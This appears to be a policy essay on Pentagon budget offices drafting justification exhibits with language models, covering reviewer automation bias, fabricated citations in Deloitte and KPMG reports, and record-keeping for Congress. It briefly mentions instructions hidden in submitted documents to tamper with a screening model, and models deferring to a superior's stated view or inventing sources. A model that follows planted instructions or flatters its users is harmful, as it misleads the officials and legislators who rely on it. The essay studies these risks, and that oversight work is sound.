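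Program offices will also learn to tailor their documents to the model. After Lavingia published his code, contractors wrote to him asking how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. A program office that knew a model would screen its R-2a could put the favoured phrases on the first page, even if the work had not changed. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in a submitted document, so an office should treat every such document as a possible source of tampering.

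The model's supplier may have money at stake too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI tools from eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft, according to Rogelberg. Drinkall lists earlier contracts from the department's AI office for agents that would help with military planning. A model could therefore be grading a budget line that would pay its own supplier or a competitor. SpaceX, for example, also builds military satellites, so it could gain if the Air Force moved money from ground radars to space systems.

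No public evidence shows that any supplier has biased a model towards its own products. The findings of Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models could favour AI spending in general without anyone intending it. Federal contracting rules have long restricted companies from evaluating their own offers, and it would be odd to apply that restriction to a company's employees but not to its model.

### Human staffs argue for their programs too

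Supporters of wider use can reply that program offices have always written one-sided papers, and that the Pentagon expects them to. The process relies on other offices to challenge those papers, and senior officials know that an Air Force paper on an Air Force radar is advocacy.

That reply is strong when the reader knows who is arguing, but weaker when a paper is labelled "AI analysis", because the reader may take it for a neutral assessment. A human advocate also takes a personal risk that a model doesn't. A colonel who has seen the radar fail a test may hesitate to promise that it works, because he will face the committee again next year. Those who would keep models out of judgement also point out that writing the case by hand can expose a gap in it.

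Models have one clear advantage over junior analysts, who may not want to write a paper against a general's favourite project. A model will write one for anyone who asks, at almost no cost. If the comptroller's office routinely requested these opposing papers, officials might see more criticism of weak programs than they do now. This would help only if someone with authority wanted to read the papers.

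Whether models yield to their users more than staff yield to their superiors is something an office could measure. It would give analysts and models the same 30 programs and tell half of each group that the boss favours the radar and the other half that he opposes it. For each group:

effect of the boss's view = average rank when he opposes the radar − average rank when he favours it

If the model ranks the radar 20th when the boss opposes it and 12th when he favours it, his opinion has moved it eight places. If his opinion moves the analysts' rankings further, the case against using models is weaker, at least on this point. The ELEPHANT results suggest that models would defer to the boss more than analysts would. But ELEPHANT compared models with people advising strangers, whom they had no reason to fear, while a budget analyst may well be afraid to contradict a general.

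## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

GenAI.mil displays a reminder to double-check its output, and supporters of wider use point out that an official still signs every document. The protection this gives Congress depends on what people do before signing and how many mistakes they notice. Nobody has published a test of budget staff reviewing a model's draft. The evidence comes from experiments on other tasks, two of them with military personnel, and from cases in which consulting firms published reports with invented sources.

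### Four jobs called "human review"

Suppose a model drafts a report to Congress on air-base defence, including the radar, and the draft contains 150 claims that someone could check against a source. Suppose also that each check takes five minutes on average. Both numbers are assumptions. An official could truthfully say that "a person reviewed it" after any of these four jobs:

| Job | What the reviewer does | Time | What can still get through |
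|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads the report or its summary, then signs | Perhaps an hour | Any error that sounds plausible |
| Spot check | Traces 15 claims to their sources | 1¼ hours | Most errors in the other 135 |
| Full source check | Traces all 150 claims | 12½ hours | Missing facts, and poor reasoning from correct facts |
| Independent reconstruction | Works out the main results from the original data, without using the draft | Days or weeks | Errors in the data |

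The times for approval and reconstruction are rough guesses. The time for a full source check follows from the two assumptions:

150 claims × 5 minutes = 750 minutes = 12.5 hours

Checking 150 claims at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours, two and a half times the five hours that Emil Michael claimed in June 2026 for the whole job. Even if the model wrote the draft instantly, a reviewer with five hours could check only 60 claims at that pace, and checking all 150 would leave at most two minutes for each. If Michael's figure includes review, the reviewer probably only approved the draft or spot-checked it.

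Most of the time saved would remain even after a full check. Five hours of drafting and 12.5 of checking come to 17.5 hours, compared with the 200 that Michael gave for the old method. Checking 1,400 reports a year this way would take 17,500 hours, or between eight and nine full-time jobs, which the Pentagon could easily afford. Scheduling the work would be harder, because it falls on the few people who know each subject, often just before a deadline. An analyst with ten such reports due in the same month would need 125 hours, more than three working weeks, to check them.

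The five-minute average also covers claims that need very different amounts of checking. A single figure may take a minute to check, while a claim about comparative value, the kind that worries Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, could take days.

Spot checks catch fewer errors than people might expect. If two of the 150 claims are wrong, a reviewer who picks 15 at random has about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A full source check can still miss an omission, such as the lack of any test of new software on the old radar. An analyst who began by asking what the cheapest way to detect small drones there would be would soon look for that test and find that it doesn't exist.

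### How many mistakes people notice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An analyst might copy a wrong figure because the model supplied it, or overlook a technical risk because the model left it out.

In a laboratory test, *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check a model's ratings of teaching videos, with wrong ratings planted among the correct ones. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the ratings that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four.

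Budget figures should be easier to check than video ratings, because an analyst can compare them with the right exhibit. The catch rate is more relevant to judgements such as "low technical risk". If a reviewer caught 44 per cent of bad judgements and each draft contained two, the reviewer would miss both in nearly a third of drafts (0.56² ≈ 0.31).

Medical notes are closer to budget text, because a model writes them in fluent prose and a busy professional signs them. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write such notes, cites a software vendor's comparison on one set of notes. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of the notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent. If the software was right every time, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the notes with errors. But a vendor has a reason to make its reviewer look good, and some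 of the text it flagged may have been correct.

Human review can get worse as models improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A budget analyst could easily make the same kind of error. If a model gets 99.5 per cent of figures right, the analyst will have to check about 200 figures on average to find one mistake, and may well stop checking long before that.

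A better model could still leave fewer errors in the finished document. The number that remain is:

errors left = figures × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

If a poor model gets 5 per cent of the 400 figures in a draft wrong, it makes 20 errors, and an alert reviewer who misses a fifth of them leaves four. If a good model gets 0.5 per cent wrong, it makes two errors, and a bored reviewer who misses four-fifths of them leaves 1.6 on average. These rates are invented, but they show why weaker checking doesn't by itself prove that an office was better off with the old model, even though the reviewer's signature now adds less assurance.

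The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Correcting a budget figure can take a lot of extra work. If the radar's $40 million should be $38 million, someone has to change the R-2a, the program element's total on the R-1 and any paper that quotes either figure.

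Asking the model to explain its answer may not help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, and other research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task. A reviewer can easily check a $40 million figure if the model links to the line in the R-2a that contains it, but not if the model only gives a persuasive argument that the figure is reasonable.

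### Where people did better

Some of the worst results come from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by working quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. These findings are more encouraging for review by experienced cost analysts than for review by officers new to budget work.

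Military training may help too. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a hypothetical target to identify, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the general public in nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited had volunteered, in return for a small course bonus. Horowitz, who has argued for faster adoption of AI at the Pentagon, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

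In a study called *Black Box Warfare*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced their distrust and led them to weigh its recommendations more thoughtfully. Schneier (2026) reproduces the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

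People may be more cautious about targeting than about budgeting. An officer deciding on a strike knows that people could die, whereas a wrong year in a funding table looks like any other number. People can also err by distrusting a correct output. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading and shot the plane down. A budget analyst who dismisses a model's correct warning that two exhibits don't match makes the same kind of error, with far smaller consequences.

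People seem to resist bad advice better when they have already formed a view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The experts in *EduPanel* had their own ratings, and by the study's percentages, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error. But the experts also rarely adopted the model's correct ratings, so they gained little from its help. In a budget office, an analyst could list the ten weakest air-defence programs before opening the model's list, then look into the differences.

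A second model can also help a human reviewer. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't count false alarms, so a person might have had to sort through many to find the 93. For the radar, several models might together find most of the wrong figures and still overlook the missing software test.

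### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, cost about $290,000, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). Six of its footnotes cited a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that doesn't exist. The report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

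Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Finding them required knowledge of the subject but no special software. He knew Crawford's field, had never heard of the book and thought its title sounded preposterous.

Emails that the department later released show one check of the report. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, including broken links and a missing page number. Footnote 47 was on the list because its link didn't work. Footnote 48 cited the non-existent book but had no link to test, so it wasn't on the list. The department had until the following evening to send any other comments. There may have been other reviews that the emails don't cover, but nobody stopped the report.

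Deloitte at first played down the problem, writing to the department on 22 August that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later a journalist asked about the quotations from the court case, and Deloitte eventually had to rewrite its summary of that case in the body of the report.

The released papers also contain a source-by-source check of Deloitte's footnotes, which marks more than 40 entries in the final report as needing review. Some of the problems were trivial, such as a web page with a new date, but for many other entries the checker couldn't find the source. The checker probably missed at least one wrong reference, having accepted one 2018 article by the legal scholar Terry Carney as accurate under two different journals. The checker also accepted a footnote whose web address ended in "dewr.gov.au+2dewr.gov.au+2", which looks like text copied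 from a chatbot's list of sources.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but didn't know that Deloitte had also used it to complete citations and summarise the court case. In a letter of 8 September, a deputy secretary at DEWR wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587.11. After a full review overseen by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the report but kept its findings and recommendations. These may well be sound, but some of the evidence cited in July did not exist, and the department had paid for advice "underpinned by clear evidence".

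### KPMG's withdrawn report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero investigated the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published on 12 June 2026, and judged only five accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had wrong titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero then checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claims. Twelve did, seven partly did, and 14 did not. KPMG had cited one article as evidence that a Dutch telecoms company used AI agents, but the agents in the article were people. It had also cited a 2019 press release for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway, but the release doesn't mention AI.

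GPTZero sells software that checks citations, so it benefits from finding bad ones. But the Financial Times also verified the errors, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about them.

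It's less clear how the report got through KPMG's review. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations or claims, but that is a guess based on the pattern of errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how much of the work it did. Some KPMG firms issued national versions that were nearly identical apart from their forewords and contact details, and each firm could have assumed that the central office had checked the text.

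These cases don't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports passed review and were correct. Like KPMG and Deloitte, PwC has published reports with fabricated citations. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records four, published between 2024 and 2026.

In both the Deloitte and KPMG cases, people with direct knowledge of the subject could see the errors. Rudge knew Crawford's work, and UBS knew its own technology. A budget office could get a similar check by sending each draft to the engineers who run the program. They would notice if it described the wrong radar, but would have less reason to correct an error that made their radar look better.

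### Why a budget office is a hard place to check

Rudge had no deadline and could follow up whatever looked odd. Budget staff often review documents in the last days before a submission, while answering questions about several others. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on pilots, doctors and military operators that explains over-reliance on automation as a problem of limited attention. If so, telling overloaded analysts to be more careful won't achieve much unless they also have less work.

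Managers decide how much to reward checking. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that institutions that reward speed come to treat judgement as "friction to be minimized". The article is about battlefield decisions, but budget offices could develop the same habit. If a manager praises the team that finishes a report in five hours, the next team has little reason to spend another 12.5 hours on checking.

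A report to Congress also passes through several offices, and each signature can make the next reviewer less careful. The action officer assumes the drafter checked the figures, the division chief assumes the action officer did, and the senior official sees two signatures. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer who feels solely responsible catches 44 per cent of errors. Three reviewers who rely on each other might catch only 10 per cent each. If they work independently, together they catch:

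1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

So three reviewers can catch fewer errors than one. A model may make this worse, because a reader can mistake it for another reviewer. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume the machine has already vetted its answer.

Military sign-offs could be unreliable even before language models arrived. Burke, in Small Wars Journal, cites a 2015 study which found that many military leaders skipped required counselling sessions with their subordinates and made up the dates. Budget staff may take more care with money than those leaders took with personnel paperwork, but under pressure they could also mark a model's output "human reviewed" without checking it if nobody verifies the review.

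Junior staff often write the first draft, and military officers usually change jobs every two or three years. An officer who knows why the Air Force chose a radar in 2026 will probably have left before Congress asks about it in 2028. A successor can check the draft against last year's budget book, but this won't catch errors the draft repeats from that book.

Over time, models may also reduce the number of people who can review their work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but led to the least learning. Today's senior analysts learned to build a case by writing many cases themselves, and a junior analyst who spends three years editing a model's drafts gets less of that practice.

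Nobody has measured this loss of skill in a budget office, and it may be small. Analysts who mostly updated the dates in old exhibits weren't learning much either. A model that takes over that work could give them time to examine a few programs properly. An office could protect the skill by having each new analyst build several cases a year without a model.

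## Whether Congress and auditors can trace how a figure or claim was made

When reviewers inside the Pentagon miss an error, people outside it can still find it, but they see the finished document and little of the work behind it. A committee aide who doubts the radar's $40 million would want to know where the figure came from, who ruled out new software for the old radar, and whether a person or a model wrote the paragraph about it. No auditor has published an attempt to trace such a paragraph to its source, so the available evidence is less direct: the text of laws and directives, audits of the Pentagon's accounts, and a dispute about chatbots in the White House.

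### Who checks from outside

Under the Constitution, the government can take money from the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it. Congressional committees use the Pentagon's justification books to decide on each budget line, then follow up through hearings and mandated reports. If the answers don't satisfy them, they can ask GAO, Congress's audit office, to investigate. GAO's staff can request documents and interview officials, but they examine only some programs, and they would rarely examine a $40 million upgrade. The department's inspector general works inside the Pentagon but also reports to Congress.

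A 1990 law makes the inspector general responsible for the Pentagon's yearly financial audit, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon had its first full audit in 2018 and has never passed. It failed for the ninth year in a row on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*. International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* explains that auditors gave no opinion, which is not a finding of theft, because they couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were reliable.

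Some parts of the department do pass their audits. Jules Hurst, now the comptroller, told Reuters that 14 of the 25 units with their own accounts had passed, up from 11 a year earlier. Breaking Defense counted 12, with four more expected by February 2027, according to UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*. Both reports give 56 per cent as the share of assets with clean opinions, but the second report's figure includes the four late results. Hurst was therefore probably counting some opinions that auditors hadn't yet issued, although adding all four to Breaking Defense's count gives 16, not 14.

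The law requires the Pentagon to get a clean audit opinion on the whole department by 31 December 2028. In *DOD Financial Management*, Khan (2026) told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the Pentagon had changed its method to meet that date. It used to concentrate on fixing its controls, the routine checks that keep figures reliable as staff enter them. It now tests large samples by hand, with AI tools where needed, to gather evidence for the largest balances, and it won't prioritize fixing key controls for at least two years. The Pentagon could therefore get a clean opinion for 2028 while its systems still give managers unreliable figures during the year.

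### Auditing the money and auditing the argument

Congress would learn little from a clean audit opinion about why the Air Force asked for the radar. If auditors in late 2029 examined the radar's first year of spending, they might find that Congress provided $40 million, that the Air Force signed a contract for $30 million, and that the invoices match the ledger. The accounts could be in order even if the justification was wrong because nobody had tested new software on the old radar. Financial auditors check whether the accounts fairly show what happened to the money, not whether the Air Force needed the radar.

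Auditors might not look at the radar at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that they rely on random samples and see only a fraction of transactions. For a department that spends over $1 trillion a year, $40 million is about one dollar in 25,000. An analyst would draft the radar's R-2a around the end of 2027, and any audit of the spending would come nearly two years later.

GAO and the inspector general examine reasoning when they review a program's performance. A GAO team could ask the Air Force for the study behind its claim that new software wouldn't be enough. An analyst who wrote the claim herself may still have an engineer's email to support it, but if a model wrote it and she didn't change it, she may have nothing to hand over. GAO would struggle to tell whether the evidence never existed or someone deleted it.

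### The rules in December 2026

Staff who use a model to draft a budget exhibit work under several sets of rules, most of them written for other purposes. Three important texts date from 2026. Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy in January (Department of War (2026)), and the President signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) in June. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* to 21 August.

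| Rule | What it demands | What it leaves open for a budget exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Records Act and the August guidance | Adequate records of decisions and essential transactions | Each agency judges which prompts and drafts count |
| The department's Financial Management Regulation | Set contents for each exhibit | The chapters on procurement and research exhibits are older than ChatGPT |
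| The department's 2020 principle that AI be traceable | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation for AI systems | It covers how the department builds and fields a system, not who wrote a particular paragraph |
| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact uses | National security systems are exempt, and drafting an exhibit probably isn't high-impact |
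| January 2026 AI strategy | New models in use within 30 days of public release | It has no provision on records or disclosure |
| NSPM-11 | Testing, and government approval before a supplier materially changes a system | It has no provision on keeping records or telling Congress |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | A testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee | The department had set up none of them by August 2026 |

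The August guidance, the January strategy and NSPM-11 do not require anyone to tell Congress that a model wrote a document, so an analyst could comply with all three and still send Congress a model's paragraph without a label. Another text may impose that duty. The authorisation act and the financial regulation are very long, committees often attach instructions to their bills, and NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex.

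The rules for an AI tool can depend on which computer system the analyst uses. By law, a "national security system" generally doesn't include routine business applications such as payroll and finance, unless the system handles classified information. A tool that drafts the radar's unclassified R-2a therefore probably falls under M-25-21. A tool that reads the classified five-year database would fall under a separate policy that NSPM-11 ordered by early September 2026. That policy was to include reporting requirements and follow M-25-21 as far as appropriate, so it might fill some of the gaps. NSPM-11 also cancelled the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its guidance.

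NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but the duties it lists in that provision concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The privacy group EPIC calls even those promises "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). An official who signed a wrong budget figure would have to answer for it under older rules.

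Under the January strategy, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements unless a statute imposes them. If the comptroller ordered every office to save the prompts behind its exhibits, the board could presumably waive that order as an obstacle to speed, though it couldn't waive the Federal Records Act. A record-keeping duty would therefore be safer in a statute than in a Pentagon regulation.

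The comptroller might have trouble enforcing an order to save prompts. In a report of 30 November 2026, GAO said it had found no document giving the comptroller power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policies, according to International Business Times UK. The services' secretaries report directly to Hegseth. GAO was concerned about fraud, but the same obstacle would apply to saving prompts. The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's recommendation to clarify who has authority.

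Testing rules also need people to carry them out. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that no office in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required. Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office responsible for AI governance has also lost staff. The department relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks. Kane and Chaudhry were writing mainly about targeting, and one of them works for an organisation that campaigns on AI safety. An office that can't test a targeting model is unlikely to have staff available to test models on budget tables, though testing a model on published exhibits would be much easier and wouldn't require combat conditions.

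### What an office may throw away

The August guidance from the National Archives comes closest to answering what happens to an analyst's prompts. It starts from the rule that using AI doesn't in itself create a federal record. An agency has to consider how staff used the material, including whether they relied on it for a decision, shared it with others or put it into an agency system. Applied to the radar, those factors lead to roughly these results:

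| Material | Likely a federal record? | When the office may destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The final R-2a | Yes | When the schedule for that kind of document allows |
| A model's draft that the analyst saved and sent to a colleague | Yes | Possibly as soon as the final R-2a exists |
| A prompt that she saved in the office's files and sent to a colleague | Yes | Possibly as soon as the final R-2a exists |
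| A prompt that she kept only for her own convenience | No | At any time |
| An automatic log of everyone's queries | Only if the office captures it and uses it for official business | At any time until then |
| Code that staff wrote for an agent | Yes | When the schedule for software allows |
| Gemini or ChatGPT itself | No | The rules don't apply |

Drafts are short-lived because they count as intermediary records, which staff use to create a later record. An agency may destroy them once the later record exists. This is reasonable for most paperwork, but in the radar case the agency could destroy the evidence as soon as the exhibit goes to Congress, before any aide has been able to ask about it.

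A model's list of programs to cut would be a harder case. If officials discussed the list and chose from it, they relied on it in a decision, which is a strong reason to treat it as a record. The office could still call it an intermediary step towards the final memo and delete it. An objector could cite the guidance, which expects agencies' record-keeping policies to allow "a proper scrutiny by the Congress". Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, notes that agencies themselves decide when a personal convenience becomes a record, which leaves much room for interpretation.

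Under the guidance, an agency may require staff who answer public requests for documents to save any prompts they used in the search, because the agency might later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. A budget office has a similar reason to save its prompts, since it may have to explain an exhibit to a committee. The guidance allows the office to require staff to save them but doesn't oblige it to.

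### Where the trail breaks

An auditor can't repeat the work from a saved prompt alone, because the model may answer differently the next time, as it did in the Stevens sessions. The office therefore also has to keep the original answer and any documents the analyst uploaded. If the prompt was "shorten this and make the case stronger," for example, an auditor can learn almost nothing from it without the text that "this" referred to.

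The model will probably have changed as well. The January strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release. If a supplier releases one every four months, about five will have appeared between the drafting of the radar's R-2a and the audit of its first year. NSPM-11 is meant to stop suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help officials learn when a model changed, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the old version or record which version was used for each exhibit.

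A model can also disappear for political reasons. Vincent reported that in early 2026 the Pentagon ordered staff to purge Anthropic's products from all national security systems after the dispute over the company's contract terms. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command had used Claude, through a Palantir system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Once staff had carried out the purge, nobody could have rerun an old request with the same model on the same system. A judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but the ruling could not restore any logs that staff had already deleted.

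Claude was never added to GenAI.mil, so it can't have drafted an exhibit there, and no public evidence connects it to budget work. But any supplier could have the same kind of dispute with the department. The Air Force's closure of NIPRGPT had a similar effect without any dispute, because users lost their chat histories.

Custom agents add a different problem, because the person who wrote an agent's instructions may have left. Suppose a captain builds an agent that turns engineers' notes into R-2a text. To avoid trouble with continuing resolutions, he tells it to describe upgrades as continuing work wherever it can. Colleagues like the results and start using the agent. The captain moves to another base in 2027, and a year later a committee asks why 60 exhibits describe new projects as continuing work. The analysts who wrote the exhibits never saw the instruction. Staff have built so many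 agents on GenAI.mil that finding the ones used for budget exhibits would require a register of owners.

Classification can hide a source from people otherwise entitled to ask about it. The radar's R-2a might refer to a growing drone threat on the basis of a secret intelligence assessment. Committee staff with clearances can ask to see the assessment, but outside researchers can't. Models could make the link harder to follow even for cleared staff. The January strategy calls for giving users access to them "at all classification levels", so an analyst could have a model on a secret network write a paragraph from public and secret documents. She could then remove the secret details and move the paragraph to an unclassified exhibit. The prompt and sources would stay on the secret network, and unless she recorded the connection, an auditor would have nothing linking them to the exhibit.

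Asking the model to explain itself doesn't fill any of these gaps. If an aide asks in 2028 why a model rejected the software option in 2027, the model has no record of the earlier session unless someone gives it the transcript. It will produce a sensible reason whether or not that reason affected the original answer. The intermediate steps that newer models write out before answering are worth keeping because they were produced during the original work, but they can also leave out something that influenced the answer.

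People misremember their reasons too, and a colonel defending his program may make his reasoning sound better than it was. But a committee can question him under oath, compare his account with his colleagues' and check it against his emails. An audit trail, a record made at the time, is valuable because it lets an outsider reconstruct the result without relying on anyone's later account.

### The House letter of October 2026

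The clearest demand from Congress so far for records of AI use concerns the White House. On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to President Trump after reports that he had consulted the chatbot Grok about capturing Venezuela's president. They argued that any prompts he or his staff had submitted for official purposes, and the answers, belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve them (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

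Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, the subjects included whether the White House keeps records of conversations on commercial platforms, whether suppliers can see or retain them, and how it logs and audits what staff do. The same questions would suit a budget office. As members of the minority party, Raskin and Garcia couldn't force an answer on their own.

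A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The reported reply did not specify which prompts the official thought the law covered. The Justice Department had concluded in April that the law in question, the Presidential Records Act, was unconstitutional, according to House Democrats' Litigation Task Force's *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief*. In May, a federal court ordered several White House offices to comply with the act, according to DRG News (2026).

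The Federal Records Act, rather than the Presidential Records Act, covers the Pentagon. Raskin and Garcia claimed that official prompts at the White House "plainly fall within" the definition of presidential records. The National Archives asks other agencies to decide case by case whether prompts count as records. A prompt about cutting the radar could therefore have a stronger claim to protection if a presidential adviser typed it than if an Air Force analyst did.

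Their letter also describes a case in which officials traced a false claim in time. A military intelligence report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. As forces prepared to intercept the ship, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The letter relies on press reports for this account and doesn't explain how the officials found out. A false claim in a budget exhibit would rarely get such urgent attention, because no imminent military operation would depend on it.

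### When models write the reports and read them

Congress may soon have its own reasons not to examine reports closely. Suppose the Air Force uses a model to draft a 60-page report on air-base defence for a committee. The aide responsible has 30 other reports to read and asks a model to summarise this one in half a page. The member reads the summary. Each step is easy with existing tools.

Warnings could disappear along the way. If the first model keeps the warning about the radar's missing chip 90 per cent of the time, and the second keeps it 90 per cent of the time when it's there, then:

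chance that the member sees the warning = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The member would miss the warning in about one case out of five. These rates are invented, and in practice the two models may tend to omit the same kinds of warning. If so, those kinds would vanish nearly every time, while warnings that the first model kept might usually survive the second. The aide couldn't discover the pattern by comparing the summary with the report, because the report would already lack the warning.

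The process could also waste effort on both sides. An Air Force analyst might have five facts about the radar. A model expands them into ten pages because Congress expects a report, and another model reduces the ten pages to five facts. The member might then get the original five, or a list in which a model has replaced one of them with a claim the analyst never made.

Aides have always skimmed reports, and a careful summary may serve a member better than a report nobody opens. A committee aide could also use a model to check the new report, by loading it with the last three years of justification books and asking for every figure that differs. That would catch some errors the Air Force missed, because the model would have older sources as well as the Air Force's latest account. It wouldn't help check the claim that new software had failed if none of those books mentions a test.

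### The case for private deliberation

The Pentagon would have a reasonable case for refusing if a committee demanded every prompt behind the radar's R-2a. Presidents of both parties have argued that staff give franker advice when they don't expect outsiders to read it, and courts recognise a privilege for internal deliberations. The executive branch also treats its budget choices as confidential until the President's request goes to Congress. These arguments have long been made about memos and meetings, and they apply quite well to prompts.

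A good analyst should ask a model for the weakest points in the case for the radar. If she knows that a committee will read the prompt, she may not ask, because the answer would give the radar's opponents arguments to use against it. An office might also ask for ten possible cuts and reject nine of them. If the list leaked, nine contractors and their representatives in Congress would start defending programs that nobody intended to cut. An adversary could also learn from the list which defences the Air Force values least.

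Prompts are also closer to thinking aloud than most documents are. An analyst may type a half-formed idea, see that it's wrong and move on. The National Archives treats uncirculated rough notes as personal files for much the same reason. If every such exchange became a permanent record open to Congress, cautious staff might go back to discussing options by phone, leaving Congress and auditors with less to examine than before.

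This argument is a much stronger reason to limit who sees a record than to destroy it. The office could save the analyst's prompts and show them only to GAO or the inspector general, and only when someone questions the exhibit. The privilege is also weaker for facts than for opinions. An analyst's doubts about the radar are deliberation, but which database supplied the $40 million is a fact, and so is whether a software test took place. An official can disclose both without revealing anyone's advice.

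## What adequate review and record-keeping would require

An office that shows its prompts only to GAO or the inspector general still has to decide what else to keep, who checks an exhibit before it goes to Congress, and how much checking is enough. No published standard appears to cover budget staff who draft with a language model. A budget office could adapt most of its rules for review and record-keeping from the standards that auditors, cost estimators and banks have for similar work.

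### Standards to borrow

Federal auditors follow the Yellow Book, formally GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). The current revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. Its documentation standard would suit other work too. According to GAO's *Audit Documentation*, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to an audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, where its evidence came from and what it concluded. The standard for cost estimates is stricter. Under GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process*, an analyst who doesn't know the program should be able to replicate the estimate. These standards cover audits and cost estimates, so they don't bind the person who drafts the radar's R-2a.

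GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists questions an auditor should ask an agency about an AI system, such as who is responsible for it and how the agency tested it. GAO published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, with older systems in mind.

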